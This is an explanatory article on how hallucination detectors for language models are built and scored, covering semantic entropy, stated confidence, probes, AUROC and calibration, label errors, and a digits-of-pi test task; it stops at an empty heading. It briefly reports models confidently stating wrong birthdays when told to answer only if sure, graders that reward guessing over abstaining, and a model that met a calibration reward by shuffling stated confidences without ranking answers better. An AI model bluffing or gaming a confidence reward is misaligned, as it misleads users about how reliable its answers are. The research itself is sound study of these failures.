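# Testing hallucination detectors for language models on tasks with computable answers, such as digits of pi

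## What a hallucination detector does and how it is scored

A hallucination detector gives each output of a language model a score intended to separate wrong outputs from right ones. A hallucination here is a plausible-sounding output that is false. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* defines hallucinations similarly, as "plausible but false statements generated by language models", though some studies use other definitions. A false answer usually reads just like a true one, so the detector's score is meant to help readers decide which answers to check. Researchers test a detector on outputs they already know to be right or wrong. Tasks with computable answers, such as stating digits of pi, doing sums or multiplying matrices, suit such tests because a program can produce the correct answer.

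### Why a language model can state falsehoods fluently

A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a token is a short word or a piece of a longer one), given the text so far. To produce an answer, a program draws one token according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the step. An answer y of L tokens to a question x therefore has the probability

P(y | x) = P(y₁ | x) × P(y₂ | x, y₁) × … × P(y_L | x, y₁, …, y_(L−1)).

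No step in this procedure checks whether the answer is true. In pretraining, the first stage of training, an optimiser adjusts the model so that its probabilities fit a large body of text. Spelling and grammar patterns recur constantly in such text, so the model reproduces them with few errors. A private person's birthday may occur once or never, but the model has still learned the form a birthday takes, so it completes the sentence with a well-formed date that may be wrong.

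Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, prove that pretraining pushes models towards such errors even when the training text contains none. Their proof turns the model into a classifier. Let V be the set of valid statements and E the set of plausible errors. Take a mixture of half valid statements and half random errors, and count a statement as valid when the model gives it a probability above 1/|E|. The share of errors in what the model generates then obeys

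error rate ≥ 2 × (misclassification rate) − |V|/|E| − δ,

where δ measures a kind of miscalibration that tends to be small after pretraining. For a birthday absent from the training text, the classifier can do little better than a coin flip, and 364 wrong dates stand beside the right one, so the bound can come close to 1. In a simplified setting they also derive a floor from facts that occur only once. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear exactly once, a pretrained model should hallucinate on at least 20% of birthdays. Capitals of countries, which recur all the time, cause little trouble.

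Later training reduces these errors, but Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual way of grading models counteracts this. Most benchmarks give a point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know", so a model that always answers outscores one that abstains when it is likely to be wrong. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) give an example in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, a preprint of the same work. In May 2025, they asked DeepSeek-V3, an open-weight model, for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to respond only if it knew. In three attempts it answered 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, all of them wrong, since his birthday is in autumn.

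### Two kinds of uncertainty

Many detectors measure variation like that between the three dates, but some variation is harmless. *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of answering "What is the capital of France?" with "Paris", "It's Paris" and "France's capital Paris". The wording differs, but all three answers are true. Researchers call variation that would remain even for someone who knew everything relevant aleatoric uncertainty. The three birthdays show epistemic uncertainty, which comes from missing knowledge and would disappear if the model had learnt the date. A good detector responds only to epistemic uncertainty.

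In practice, the distinction between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty is less clear. Bickford Smith and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty*, argue that machine-learning papers use each term for several different mathematical quantities, and that a popular estimate of how much uncertainty more data would remove can be very inaccurate. Farquhar and colleagues do not try to separate the two kinds in their analysis.

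### What goes into a detector

A detector gives each language model output one number. A confidence score is higher when the output is more likely to be correct. Changing the sign of an uncertainty score turns it into a confidence score. Detectors differ mainly in what they take as input.

The input that takes the least computation to obtain is the set of probabilities the model has already assigned to its own tokens. P(y | x) can serve directly as a confidence score, but it shrinks with length. For example, 20 tokens at 0.95 each give 0.36, and 40 such tokens give 0.13, although no single token was in much doubt. Averaging the logarithms of the probabilities over the tokens removes most of this effect. Another option is entropy, −Σ p log p over the candidates for each next token, which is zero when one candidate has all the probability and grows as the probability spreads out. In *Benchmarking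 Uncertainty Quantification Methods for Large Language Models with LM-Polygraph*, Vashurin, Fadeeva and colleagues (2025) compared detectors on eleven tasks and judged that these simple scores often do as well as scores that take much more computation. However, the simple scores do not separate the two kinds of uncertainty, since a right answer with many possible wordings has its probability spread over all of them.

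Semantic entropy, the method of Farquhar and colleagues, is meant to fix this by measuring agreement among repeated samples. It samples ten answers to the same question and groups them into clusters by meaning. Two answers have the same meaning if a second language model judges that each implies the other in the context of the question. The method then adds up the probabilities of the answers in each cluster and computes the entropy over clusters. If the model's probabilities are unavailable, it uses the share of samples in each cluster instead.

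In both examples, the three samples are distinct strings, so their entropy is ln 3, or about 1.10. After clustering, the capitals form a single group with entropy 0, while the birthdays remain in three groups and their entropy stays at 1.10. The method takes roughly ten times as much computation as generating a single answer, according to a blog post of the same title by OATML, the Oxford group behind the method.

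Semantic entropy misses errors that a model repeats consistently. A model that gives the same wrong date every time gets an entropy of 0, just as it would if the date were right. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge this and aim to detect only what they call confabulations, claims that are both wrong and arbitrary, in the sense that another random draw might have changed them. Semantic entropy can also be high when every answer is right. If the question is "Name a city in France", then "Paris", "Lyon" and "Marseille" land in different clusters, because clustering removes only variation in wording.

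A third kind of detector needs only text. The prompt asks the model to answer and to state how likely its answer is to be correct. These stated confidences tend to cluster at the high end. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (Wang, Luo and colleagues, 2026) sampled ten responses per question from three models on a set of mathematics problems. Fewer than 5% of the responses had a stated confidence below 0.5, and most wrong answers also had high stated confidence. *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues, 2022) uses a variant called P(True), which shows the model its own answer, asks whether it is true, and measures the probability of the token "True". This gives a finer scale than a stated number but requires access to token probabilities.

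A probe is a small classifier, often a linear one, that uses a model's internal activations (the numbers it computes while processing text) to predict whether its output is right. To build one, a researcher collects many outputs, labels each as right or wrong, records the activations and fits the classifier to them. A probe therefore needs labels before it can score anything, whereas token probabilities and sample agreement need them only to test the detector. *Detection Without Correction* (Roy, Misra and colleagues, 2026) emphasises the practical advantage that a probe can be read before the model produces the first token of its answer.

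### Ranking and calibration

Suppose a model gives five answers, three right and two wrong. A detector scores the right ones 0.9, 0.8 and 0.4, and the wrong ones 0.7 and 0.3. Pairing each right answer with each wrong one makes six pairs. The right answer scores higher in every pair except the one that matches 0.4 with 0.7, so the detector's AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83.

AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the probability that a randomly chosen right output gets a higher confidence score than a randomly chosen wrong one. *Evaluating Persistent Calibration under Evolving Model Knowledge* (2026) specifies that a tie counts as half. A perfect detector therefore has an AUROC of 1, and one that gives every output the same score has an AUROC of 0.5, the same as chance.

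Since AUROC depends only on order, it ignores whether a score of 0.8 means that 80% of such answers are right. That property is calibration, and its common measure is the expected calibration error, or ECE. One sorts the N outputs into bins by confidence score, takes the gap between accuracy and mean confidence in each bin, and averages the gaps, weighting each by the number n_b of outputs in its bin:

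ECE = Σ_b (n_b / N) × |accuracy_b − confidence_b|.

The five answers can be split into two bins at 0.5. The upper bin holds 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7, with mean confidence 0.80 and accuracy 0.67. The lower bin holds 0.4 and 0.3, with mean confidence 0.35 and accuracy 0.50. The average gap between confidence and accuracy, weighted by the number of answers in each bin, is 0.14. The choice of bins matters a good deal with so few answers. A single bin would give 0.02, and a separate bin for each answer would give 0.38. Kadavath and colleagues use ten bins with equal numbers of predictions in each, while *JUCAL* (2026), a study of calibration in classifiers, uses fifteen bins of equal width, so ECE figures from different papers are not always comparable.

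A detector can rank answers well but be poorly calibrated, or the reverse. Dividing all five scores by ten keeps their order, so AUROC remains 0.83, but average confidence is now 0.06 while 60% of the answers are right, and ECE rises to 0.54. If every answer instead gets a score of 0.6, confidence equals accuracy and ECE is exactly 0, but AUROC is 0.5 because the scores no longer separate right answers from wrong ones.

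Both failures occur in practice. Kadavath and colleagues trained a classifier on trivia questions to predict whether a model would answer correctly. On mathematics and code, the classifier still separated the questions the model could answer from those it could not, but its probabilities were poorly calibrated. Wang and colleagues found the opposite when they trained a model with a reward for calibrated confidence. Its ECE fell, but its AUROC did not improve. The model had shifted its stated confidence among a few values it often used until the average was about right. Its accuracy was 39.1% lower on a harder set of mathematics problems than on an easier set, but its mean confidence was only 9.7% lower. *Annotation-Efficient Universal Honesty Alignment* (2025) reports a similar pattern in a method trained on few labelled examples, which had mostly low ECE but ranked answers worse than the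 competing method.

Bad calibration is easier to fix than a failure to separate right answers from wrong ones. With some labelled outputs, one can measure how often answers with a given raw score were right and report that frequency instead of the score, which is roughly what Vashurin and colleagues do. This doesn't help a detector that gives every answer 0.6, because all the answers would still share one score.

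Some researchers prefer the Brier score because it penalises both faults. It is the mean squared difference between the confidence score and the outcome (1 for right, 0 for wrong), so lower is better. The original five scores give 0.20, and the constant 0.6 gives 0.24. *ConfidenceBench* (2026) used the Brier score to compare the stated confidence of 15 recent models on 200 questions, and the most accurate model was not the best calibrated.

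### Answering selectively

People usually want a confidence score so that they can act on it. In selective answering, a system answers only when the score passes a threshold and otherwise abstains or sends the question elsewhere. With a threshold of 0.75, the example detector lets through two of the five answers, both right. At 0.5 it lets through three, one of which is wrong. With no threshold it lets through all five, two of which are wrong. Farquhar and colleagues summarise this trade-off by plotting accuracy on the most confident X% of questions against X and taking the area under the curve.

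How well a detector ranks answers determines how good the available trade-offs are, and calibration helps in choosing among them beforehand. If a wrong answer loses L points, a right one earns 1 and an abstention earns 0, Kalai and colleagues show that answering raises the expected score only when the chance of being right exceeds t = L/(1 + L). A penalty of 3 gives a threshold of 0.75, but setting the detector's threshold there makes sense only if a score of 0.75 means a 75% chance that the answer is right.

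Even a crude detector can lower the error rate this way. Kalai and colleagues had four models, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5, answer each of 4,326 short factual questions twice and abstain when the two answers disagreed. All four models gave fewer wrong answers, but also fewer right ones.

### How the detectors compare

When Farquhar and colleagues introduced semantic entropy, it reached an average AUROC of 0.790 over 30 combinations of model and task, compared with 0.691 for entropy without clustering, 0.698 for P(True) and 0.687 for a probe-like classifier. *OpenHalDet* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2026) later tested 16 detectors on 17 datasets. Semantic entropy scored between 0.59 and 0.66 on question answering and between 0.51 and 0.62 on mathematics, depending on the model. *OpenHalDet* used newer models and five samples instead of ten, so it did not repeat the original test exactly,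 but the drop is large enough that the original figure is a poor guide to what a new user should expect.

Stated confidence generally did worse than agreement among samples in the same comparison. On one small Llama model, it averaged 0.58, against 0.68 to 0.69 for three agreement methods. Stated confidence may work better in reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer. In *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (2026), the stated confidence of reasoning models separated right answers from wrong ones better than a score based on token probabilities in four of seven cases.

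The evidence on probes conflicts. *Hallucination Is Linearly Decodable from Mid-Layer Hidden States in Quantized LLMs* (2026) reports that the best probe beat the best sampling-based detector in all 12 pairings of model and dataset, by a median of 0.453 in AUROC. Because AUROC cannot exceed 1, the sampling methods must have scored 0.55 or below in half the pairings, which is close to chance, so the gap reflects weak competitors as much as strong probes. Roy and colleagues tested seven models of up to 7 billion parameters and found that confidence computed from the output beat probes in every model above 410 million.

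Much of this disagreement probably comes from the choice of test. *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (Agnimo, Korba and colleagues, 2026) scored 46 detectors on four datasets. It counts an output as a hallucination when the supplied text, or the knowledge a model should have from training, does not support it, even if the output is true. For a given model, the detectors' ranking on one dataset barely predicted their ranking on another, with an average rank correlation of 0.09 to 0.13, where 1 would mean the same order. For one model and dataset, response length was the best signal, with an AUROC of 0.75.

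These comparisons also differ in how outputs were labeled correct or wrong. Li and colleagues used GPT-4o-mini, a language model, to compare each output with reference answers. Agnimo and colleagues used human annotators for one dataset and a language model for the other three. AUROC, ECE and the error rate under selective answering all require a label for every output, and both humans and language models can label outputs incorrectly.

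## How a computed answer becomes a label, and what label errors do

Labelling with computed answers needs neither human annotators nor a second language model. The usual procedure has five steps: generate a question, compute its answer, extract the model's final answer from its output, normalise the format, and compare the two answers. Any of these steps can produce a wrong label, even when the computed answer is exact.

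### From question to label

A generated question may have more than one reasonable reading. The tenth digit of pi is 5 if counting starts after the decimal point and 3 if it starts with the leading 3. If the program counts the first way and the model counts the second way, the program will label about nine in ten of the model's answers "wrong", even if every answer is correct under the model's reading.

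A bug or limited precision can also make the computed answer wrong. In standard floating-point arithmetic, 0.1 + 0.2 gives 0.30000000000000004, so an exact comparison would reject a model's answer of 0.3. Running code that others have already checked reduces this risk. For one of its tasks, *Evaluating LLM Uncertainty in Long-Form Generation Using Deterministic Ground Truth* (Amit, Galil and El-Yaniv, 2026) ran validated solutions to programming exercises on new inputs and stored the results as the right answers.

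The SALT benchmark consists of tasks with long computable answers, such as matrix products. The prompt tells the model to put its final answer between fixed markers, and a script extracts the text between them. The script splits this text at commas or spaces into units, such as the entries of a matrix, and compares each unit with the stored unit in the same position. It ignores only differences in spacing. If the stored entry is 135, it marks both 13 and −135 as wrong.

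Extraction fails when a model omits the markers or reaches its length limit before giving the answer. Some scripts then use the last number in the output. Such a script would extract 200 from "The total is 135, which is below 200" and label a right answer "wrong". A script that accepts any output containing the stored answer can make the opposite error, because a model that lists several candidates will sometimes include the right one.

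Normalisation can do too little or too much. "1/2" and "0.5" are the same number but different strings. A script that deletes everything except digits will match "1,024" with "1024", but it will also turn −135 into 135. In a comma-separated row of numbers, the comma in "1,024" splits one entry into two and shifts every later entry by one place.

Because of such shifts, the right way to compare answers depends on the task. Suppose the stored answer is 1, 1, 1, 1, 3 and the model writes 1, 3. A position-by-position comparison marks the model's 3 as wrong because the second number should be 1. Amit and colleagues also tried an alignment algorithm that allows gaps, which would match both numbers. It raised measured accuracy across the tasks, most clearly in a logic task. They kept the strict comparison for their main results, arguing that a correct value in the wrong row of a matrix is still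 a mistake. That is reasonable for matrices, but it means that one omission can cause a long run of correctly computed values to be labeled as errors. The detector then has to predict slips in position as well as false content.

Amit and colleagues call SALT a "zero-noise" benchmark. The description fits the stored answers better than the labels, because the labels also depend on the extraction and matching rules. Still, anyone can read, rerun and correct those rules, which is much harder to do with the judgement of a person or a language model.

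### Word overlap, model judges and human annotators

Most factual questions have no computable answer, so researchers usually start from a reference answer and need a way to decide whether a differently worded output agrees with it. Counting shared words takes the least effort. ROUGE-L, originally a measure for grading summaries, finds the longest sequence of words that occurs in both texts in the same order, with gaps allowed. The length of that sequence divided by the number of words in the output is the precision, and its length divided by the number of words in the reference is the recall. The score is F1, the harmonic mean of the two, and an output that scores above some threshold, often 0.3 or 0.5, counts as right.

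*The Illusion of Progress* (2025), a study of how labels affect tests of hallucination detectors, gives examples of word-overlap scoring producing wrong labels. For a question about when *Pride and Prejudice* was written, the reference is "1813" and a model answered, "Pride and Prejudice was written by Jane Austen and published in 1813." Only one of the answer's twelve words matches the reference, so F1 is 2/13, or 0.15, and at a threshold of 0.3 the answer counts as a hallucination. For a question about the number of episodes in a television season, the reference is "24 episodes" and the model answered "23 episodes". Half the words match, so F1 is 0.5 and the wrong answer counts as correct.

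The first kind of failure is the more common one in that study, which follows from the formula. When the reference is a single word, an output of n words that contains it scores 2/(n + 1), so every right answer of six words or more falls below 0.3. This can greatly change measured accuracy. On a set of questions that people had typed into Google, the accuracy of Mistral-7B, a small open-weight model, was 7.8% with ROUGE labels and 39.0% with labels from a language model.

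A language model used as a judge reads the question, the reference and the output, then gives a verdict. This handles paraphrase and extra detail much better than counting words, but the verdict depends on the judge and its instructions. *The Illusion of Progress* used GPT-4o-mini as the judge, with "correct", "incorrect" and "refuse" as the possible verdicts. It then counted refusals as hallucinations, although a model that declines to answer has stated nothing false. In one setting, 692 of 3,610 outputs were refusals, so a detector could score much better there just by recognising them.

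Judges also differ widely in quality. *MonperrusBench* (Monperrus, 2026) asked language models for a biography of the computer scientist Martin Monperrus, who marked the false statements himself. Five judge models then received a list of all the known false statements and had to find which ones occurred in each biography. Their F1 scores against the human labels ranged from 0.29 for GPT-4o-mini to 0.93 for a preview of Gemini 3 Pro. GPT-4o-mini probably does better in its usual role of comparing a short answer with a reference, which is easier than searching a long text for listed errors.

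Researchers check cheaper labeling methods against human annotation, but human annotation also has limits. In *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models*, Santilli, Goliński and colleagues (2025) had four people label each of 450 answers. They were told to judge whether the answer matched the reference and to disregard their own knowledge. This makes annotators more consistent, but they will reproduce any mistake in the reference. Even people checking their own biographies can make mistakes. The text of *MonperrusBench* reports eight false statements in GPT-4's output, while its ranking of models reports seven.

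The most direct comparison of the three methods is in *The Illusion of Progress*, for which three volunteers each labelled the same 200 answers by Mistral-7B. The volunteers agreed well with one another, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.80 (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect). The judge's labels had a kappa of 0.72 with the human consensus, and ROUGE's had 0.14.

The published rates fit only one set of counts. The volunteers found 70 of the 200 answers wrong. Both ROUGE and the judge labelled 67 of these 70 as wrong. But the judge also labelled 24 right answers as wrong, and ROUGE did so with 100. When ROUGE marked an answer as a hallucination, it was therefore correct 40% of the time, compared with 74% for the judge. (One passage of the paper describes ROUGE as precise but prone to miss hallucinations, which is the reverse of its own figures.)

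These numbers probably make ROUGE look worse than it would on a random sample, because the researchers chose answers on which ROUGE and the judge disagreed. The sample must have included some agreement too, since each method found 67 of the same 70 wrong answers. The study also covers only one model and one dataset. It is good evidence that ROUGE's errors are mostly in one direction, but weaker evidence of how common they are in general.

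### Random label errors

How much label errors matter depends on whether they are related to the detector's score. Suppose first that they are unrelated, meaning that among correct outputs, the mislabelled ones have the same distribution of scores as the rest, and the same holds among incorrect outputs. Let a be the share of outputs labelled right that are actually wrong, and b the share of outputs labelled wrong that are actually right.

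AUROC compares an output labelled right with one labelled wrong. With probability (1 − a)(1 − b), both labels are correct, and the detector orders the pair correctly with probability A, its true AUROC. With probability ab, both labels are wrong, and the apparent success rate is 1 − A. In all other cases the two outputs are really both right or both wrong, and the detector can only match the labels by chance, half the time. Adding these up gives

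measured AUROC = (1 − a)(1 − b)A + ab(1 − A) + ½[a(1 − b) + b(1 − a)],

which simplifies to

measured AUROC − 0.5 = (1 − a − b) × (A − 0.5).

With a = b = 0.1, the AUROC's distance from chance (0.5) shrinks by a fifth, so a true AUROC of 0.90 is measured as 0.82. A researcher who can estimate a and b by checking a sample of labels by hand can invert the formula to recover 0.90 from 0.82.

Santilli and colleagues derive the longer form of this equation and note that a and b are properties of the labelling method, so they are the same for every detector. Random errors therefore move every detector's AUROC closer to 0.5 but keep the detectors in the same order, as long as a + b is below 1. Research on training classifiers with faulty labels uses the same model. *Noise-tolerant fair classification* (2019) describes each labelled group as a mixture of the two true groups, with a and b as the mixing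 proportions. According to *On Symmetric Losses for Learning from Corrupted Labels* (2019), Menon and colleagues showed in 2015 that optimising AUROC on such labels leads to the same classifier as optimising it on clean ones.

In a finite test, the order of the detectors is less certain. A true gap of 0.05 between two detectors becomes 0.04 when a = b = 0.1, and detecting the smaller gap with the same confidence takes roughly 1.6 times as many outputs.

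The shares a and b also depend on how often the model is right, so the same labeller lowers the measured AUROC more as models improve and real errors become rare. Suppose a labeller mislabels 5% of right outputs and 5% of wrong ones. If half the outputs are right, a and b are both 0.05, and a true AUROC of 0.90 is measured as 0.86. If the model is instead right on 900 of 1,000 questions, the labeller marks 45 right answers as wrong, along with 95 of the 100 wrong answers. Almost a third of the outputs labelled wrong are then right, and the measured AUROC falls to 0.77.

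Label errors also distort measurements of calibration. If 10% of labels are reversed at random, answers that are right 95% of the time will be labeled "right" only 86% of the time, so a perfectly calibrated score of 0.95 will look overconfident.

In an appendix, Amit and colleagues work out the case of a test with equal numbers of right and wrong outputs. With e label errors among N outputs, they find that AUROC shifts on average by

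(e/N) × |2A − 1|,

which is the formula above with a = b = e/N. A detector at chance loses nothing, while a perfect one drops to 0.90 when 10% of the labels are wrong. Their simulations with error rates of 5%, 10% and 20% agree with this. Label noise therefore costs the best detectors most, and it narrows the gaps between them.

They also derive a worst case, in which the errors fall where they do the most harm. Suppose the detector scores one right answer above every wrong answer. That answer wins all N/2 of its comparisons, out of N²/4 in total, so mislabelling it removes a share of 2/N. The largest possible shift from e errors is therefore about 2e/N, however good the detector is. In a test with 200 outputs and ten label errors, a detector with a true AUROC of 0.90 loses 0.04 on average but could lose 0.10. In practice, errors can cluster at one end of the detector's scale if the labelling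 method and the detector both respond to the same feature of an answer, even though nobody chooses the errors to do the most harm.

### Errors that favour some detectors

The 200-answer study allows a rough check of whether ROUGE's errors are random. Its counts give a = 0.09 and b = 0.60 for ROUGE, and a = 0.03 and b = 0.26 for the judge. If the errors were random, a detector with a true AUROC of 0.90 would score 0.62 with ROUGE labels and 0.78 with judge labels. The sample overstates this difference, but AUROC should still be lower with ROUGE labels than with judge labels. For many detectors it is higher, which random errors cannot explain.

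Santilli and colleagues attribute this to a bias that the labels and the detectors share, and their main example is answer length. A detector based on P(y | x), the probability of the whole answer, tends to give long answers lower scores, and so does ROUGE's F1. When ROUGE labels a long correct answer as wrong and the detector gives it a low score, the test counts that low score as a success.

This can reverse a ranking of detectors. Suppose a model gives two short right answers, two long right answers, one short wrong answer and one long wrong answer. Detector C scores every right answer 1 and every wrong answer 0, so its AUROC is 1. Detector L scores short answers 1 and long answers 0. With ties counting half, its AUROC is 0.5, because length is unrelated to correctness here. Now suppose that labelling by word overlap marks all the long answers wrong, so only the two short right answers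 are still labelled "right". Detector C's AUROC drops to 0.75, because it still scores the long right answers 1 although they are now labelled wrong. Detector L's rises to 0.875, which ranks it above Detector C.

Santilli and colleagues tested eight detection methods with four models and four question sets, varying only how the answers were labelled, in seven ways. The ranking of the methods changed with the labels. Counting the tokens or characters in an answer was competitive with real detectors when the labels came from word overlap or from similarity between text embeddings (numerical representations of meaning), but ranked last when language models judged the answers. The rankings of sequence probability, perplexity (which averages log-probabilities over tokens) and probes also changed a great deal.

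Three of the labelling methods agreed best with the human annotators: a prompted judge, a smaller model trained to check whether two texts agree, and ROUGE-L recall with a threshold of 1, which requires every word of the reference to appear in order. These three produced similar rankings of the detectors. Recall does not depend on output length, so this result fits the explanation based on length. In an earlier paper, *On a Spurious Interaction Between Uncertainty Scores and Answer Evaluation Metrics*, the same group had traced conflicting conclusions in two published comparisons to this cause, where one comparison had used word overlap and the other a language model as judge.

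*The Illusion of Progress* reports the size of the effect for two small models, averaged over three question sets. The table gives AUROC under each kind of label. Eigenscore uses the model's internal activations to measure agreement among sampled answers, and length-normalised entropy measures entropy over samples, corrected for their length.

| Detector | Mistral, ROUGE labels | Mistral, judge labels | Llama, ROUGE labels | Llama, judge labels |
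|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer length | 0.908 | 0.644 | 0.790 | 0.643 |
| Eigenscore | 0.817 | 0.656 | 0.763 | 0.686 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.782 | 0.712 | 0.751 | 0.760 |
| Perplexity | 0.737 | 0.570 | 0.715 | 0.725 |
| Length-normalised entropy | 0.679 | 0.633 | 0.547 | 0.617 |

Answer length beats all four detectors on both models with ROUGE labels, but semantic entropy comes first on both with judge labels. Eigenscore, whose scores correlate strongly with length (0.83 on Llama and 0.89 on Mistral), loses much of its apparent advantage with judge labels. Three of the four detectors did slightly better on Llama with judge labels, so the paper's conclusion that performance drops steeply for all methods is too strong.

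The largest drop the paper highlights among established detectors is for perplexity on one question set with Mistral, from 0.852 to 0.584. The paper calls this a 45.9% drop because it divides the difference by the lower figure, but dividing by the higher one gives 31%. Answer length does not easily explain this drop, because Mistral's perplexity tended to fall as answers got longer, which should have lowered the detector's score under ROUGE.

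Two other experiments in the study support the role of length more directly. When the researchers repeated the sentences in Mistral's answers four times, leaving the content unchanged, the AUROC measured with ROUGE labels rose from 0.852 to 0.964 on one question set. When they showed Mistral five examples of short answers before each question, the gap between the two kinds of label narrowed. The two AUROCs for answer length went from 0.908 and 0.644 to 0.865 and 0.693.

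Length is only partly an artefact, though. Even with judge labels, it scores well above 0.5, because the wrong answers in these tests tended to be longer. A detector may legitimately use this difference, so removing all the influence of length would also remove some real information.

Other features can have the same effect as length. Santilli and colleagues suggest rare words, which make a model less certain and reduce overlap with the reference. They recommend language models as judges, but warn that using the same model in the detector and as the judge could make their errors coincide and inflate the detector's score. Probes face an additional risk because they learn from labels. A probe trained on ROUGE labels may learn to recognise long answers, and it will then do well on any test that also uses ROUGE labels. Testing the probe on correct labels will reveal this problem but will not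 fix it. *Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection* (2026) provides a benchmark for studying such problems. It contains answers based on retrieved documents and three extra sets of labels whose errors depend on the individual sample. In the paper's experiments, label noise hindered detection.

Computed labels avoid the biases of word overlap and model judges, but faulty answer extraction can still make them depend on length. Suppose a model answers 900 of 1,000 sums correctly, but 50 of its correct answers are so long that they hit the length limit before the closing marker. The labelling script marks these 50 wrong, along with the 100 real errors. A detector that ignores length and has a true AUROC of 0.80 then has a measured AUROC of 0.70. Another detector ranks the 50 longest answers as most likely to be wrong and orders the rest with an AUROC of 0.60. Its true AUROC is 0.57,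 but its measured AUROC is 0.73, so it appears better than the first. A researcher can prevent this by raising the length limit, counting unreadable outputs separately from wrong ones, and reading a sample of the longest outputs that the script labelled wrong.

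## How the digits-of-pi task is built

In *Experts Don't Cheat*, Johnson, Tarlow and colleagues (2024) built a task from the digits of pi. They train a small language model from scratch to answer requests such as "Tell me about digit 24 of pi" with a true statement about that digit, then test whether detectors can separate the model's true statements from its false ones. The model has only a few hundred well-formed replies to choose from, and a program checks each reply whole, so extraction errors are rare.

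The researchers generate all the training text, so they know the right answer to every request, how often each true reply should occur, and how many chances the model had to learn each digit. The number of chances is very hard to find out for a commercial model, whose training text may contain the 2,000th digit of pi a handful of times or thousands of times.

### The grammar of true replies

A program writes the training replies using a probabilistic context-free grammar, a set of rules that build a sentence by replacing symbols with words or further symbols. Each rule has a fixed probability. The program first picks one of eight openings, from "That's" (21.8%) to "Sure, it is" (2%), and then adds a true statement about the digit. The statement can give the digit's value, as a numeral or a word, with or without "the number" in front. It can also say whether the digit is even or odd, spell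 out its name, or give the number of letters in the name. One reply in a hundred instead reads "Reply hazy, try again", a phrase from the Magic 8 Ball toy.

| Kind of reply | Example for the digit 3 | Share of replies | Chance that a guess is true |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value | That's the number 3 | 55.4% | 10% |
| Even or odd | It's an odd number | 18.8% | 50% |
| Spelling | It is spelled T H R E E | 12.9% | 10% |
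| Number of letters | Sure, it's spelled with 5 letters | 11.9% | 34% |
| Fixed phrase | Reply hazy, try again | 1.0% | 100% |

These shares correct what must be a misprint in the paper's appendix, which lists weights of 0.56, 0.19, 0.13 and 0.9 for the four kinds of statement. Those weights add up to 1.78, but the probabilities of all the rules for one symbol have to sum to 1, as lecture slides from the Poggio Lab at MIT explain. If the first three weights are right, the last must be 0.12.

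The trained model's own probabilities support this. In one printed example, the context already contains the reply "That is spelled with 5 letters", and the model gives the same sentence a probability of about 0.018 as a second reply. The grammar produces a statement with probability 0.99 and opens it with "That is" with probability 0.185. Dividing 0.018 by both gives about 0.10 for the letter-count rule, which is close to 0.12 and far from 0.9.

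The grammar allows 441 possible sentences, of which 57 are true replies for any given digit. Even a model that always gave the correct digit would have to spread its probability over all 57. For a 3, the most likely reply is "That's 3", at 5.0%, and the least likely is "Sure, it is the number three", at 0.14%. This spread is aleatoric uncertainty, included to make hallucinations harder to detect. A model that guessed evenly among the ten digits would give "That's 6" a probability of about 0.5%, which is higher than the probability an always-correct model gives to some true replies.

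Hand-written grammars are also useful in other experiments that need this sort of control. In *Unraveling Syntax*, Schulz, Mitropolsky and Poggio (2025) train small models on artificial languages to study how the models learn syntax, and they set the grammar's complexity and depth of recursion. The grammar for pi has no recursion. Its sentence forms should be easy to learn, which leaves the digits as the hard part.

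### Training the model

Each training example contains one request and two replies, which the program draws independently for the same digit. For digit 48, one example pairs the statement that the digit is odd with the statement that it is 5. The second reply supports pair prediction, the paper's detection method. In this method, a model learns to predict two independent answers, and if it relies on the first to predict the second, that reveals a gap in its knowledge. When the researchers test the model, they stop it after the first reply.

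The model is a transformer, the standard architecture for language models, with six layers and 19 million parameters. Its vocabulary has one token for each word, letter or numeral that can occur. The request gives the position as four separate numerals, so position 48 appears as "0 0 4 8". Training runs for 50,000 steps of 1,024 examples each, for a total of 51.2 million examples and twice as many replies. Only the replies count towards the training loss, so the model need not learn to predict the requests.

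This model probably has enough capacity to learn all the digits it is asked for. The requests cover positions 1 to 9,999, and storing that many decimal digits takes about 33,000 bits, which is very little for a network with 19 million parameters. How often the digit at each position appears in training probably matters much more than capacity.

### Why pi suits the purpose

The digits of pi never change, so the labelling program only has to look up one character in a 10,000-character file that holds every answer the task needs. The digits also have no known pattern that the model could use in place of memory. A model may get an unfamiliar sum right because it has learned a method for addition, but computing the 2,000th decimal of pi takes far more steps than a six-layer network can carry out between reading the request and starting its reply. A digit of pi is therefore like the birthdays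 discussed earlier, an arbitrary fact that the model has either stored or not.

Roba and Podnieks (2025), in *Digits of pi*, note that pi's digits cannot form a repeating sequence because pi is irrational, but nobody has proved that each digit from 0 to 9 makes up a tenth of them. The empirical evidence for equal frequencies is strong, however. They cite a search through the first trillion digits that found no pattern, and a count over 22.4 trillion digits in which single digits, pairs and triples all had frequencies consistent with the hypothesis. *Bayesian Evidence Accumulation in Experimental Mathematics* (2016) compares this hypothesis with an alternative that lets the ten digit frequencies differ, and finds that the first 100 million digits were about 10³⁰ times more likely under equal frequencies.

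Roba and Podnieks report an apparent exception. They kept a running total of the digits and compared it with 4.5 times the number of digits, its expected value if the digits were random. Over the first ten billion digits, the total stayed mostly above the expected value, by up to about 1.6 standard deviations, instead of spreading evenly around it. They conclude that pi shows no sign of obeying two laws that hold for random sequences.

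The finding is weak evidence of structure, because a running total of truly random digits also tends to stay on one side of its expected value for long stretches. It also would not help a guesser, because an excess of 1.6 standard deviations after ten billion digits raises the average digit only from 4.5 to about 4.50005.

The early digits of pi matter more for this task than the trillions that follow. The most common digit among the first 10,000 is 5, which occurs 1,046 times. A model that always answered 5 would be right 10.5% of the time over that range, barely better than the 10% expected from guessing uniformly at random.

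### How often the model sees each digit

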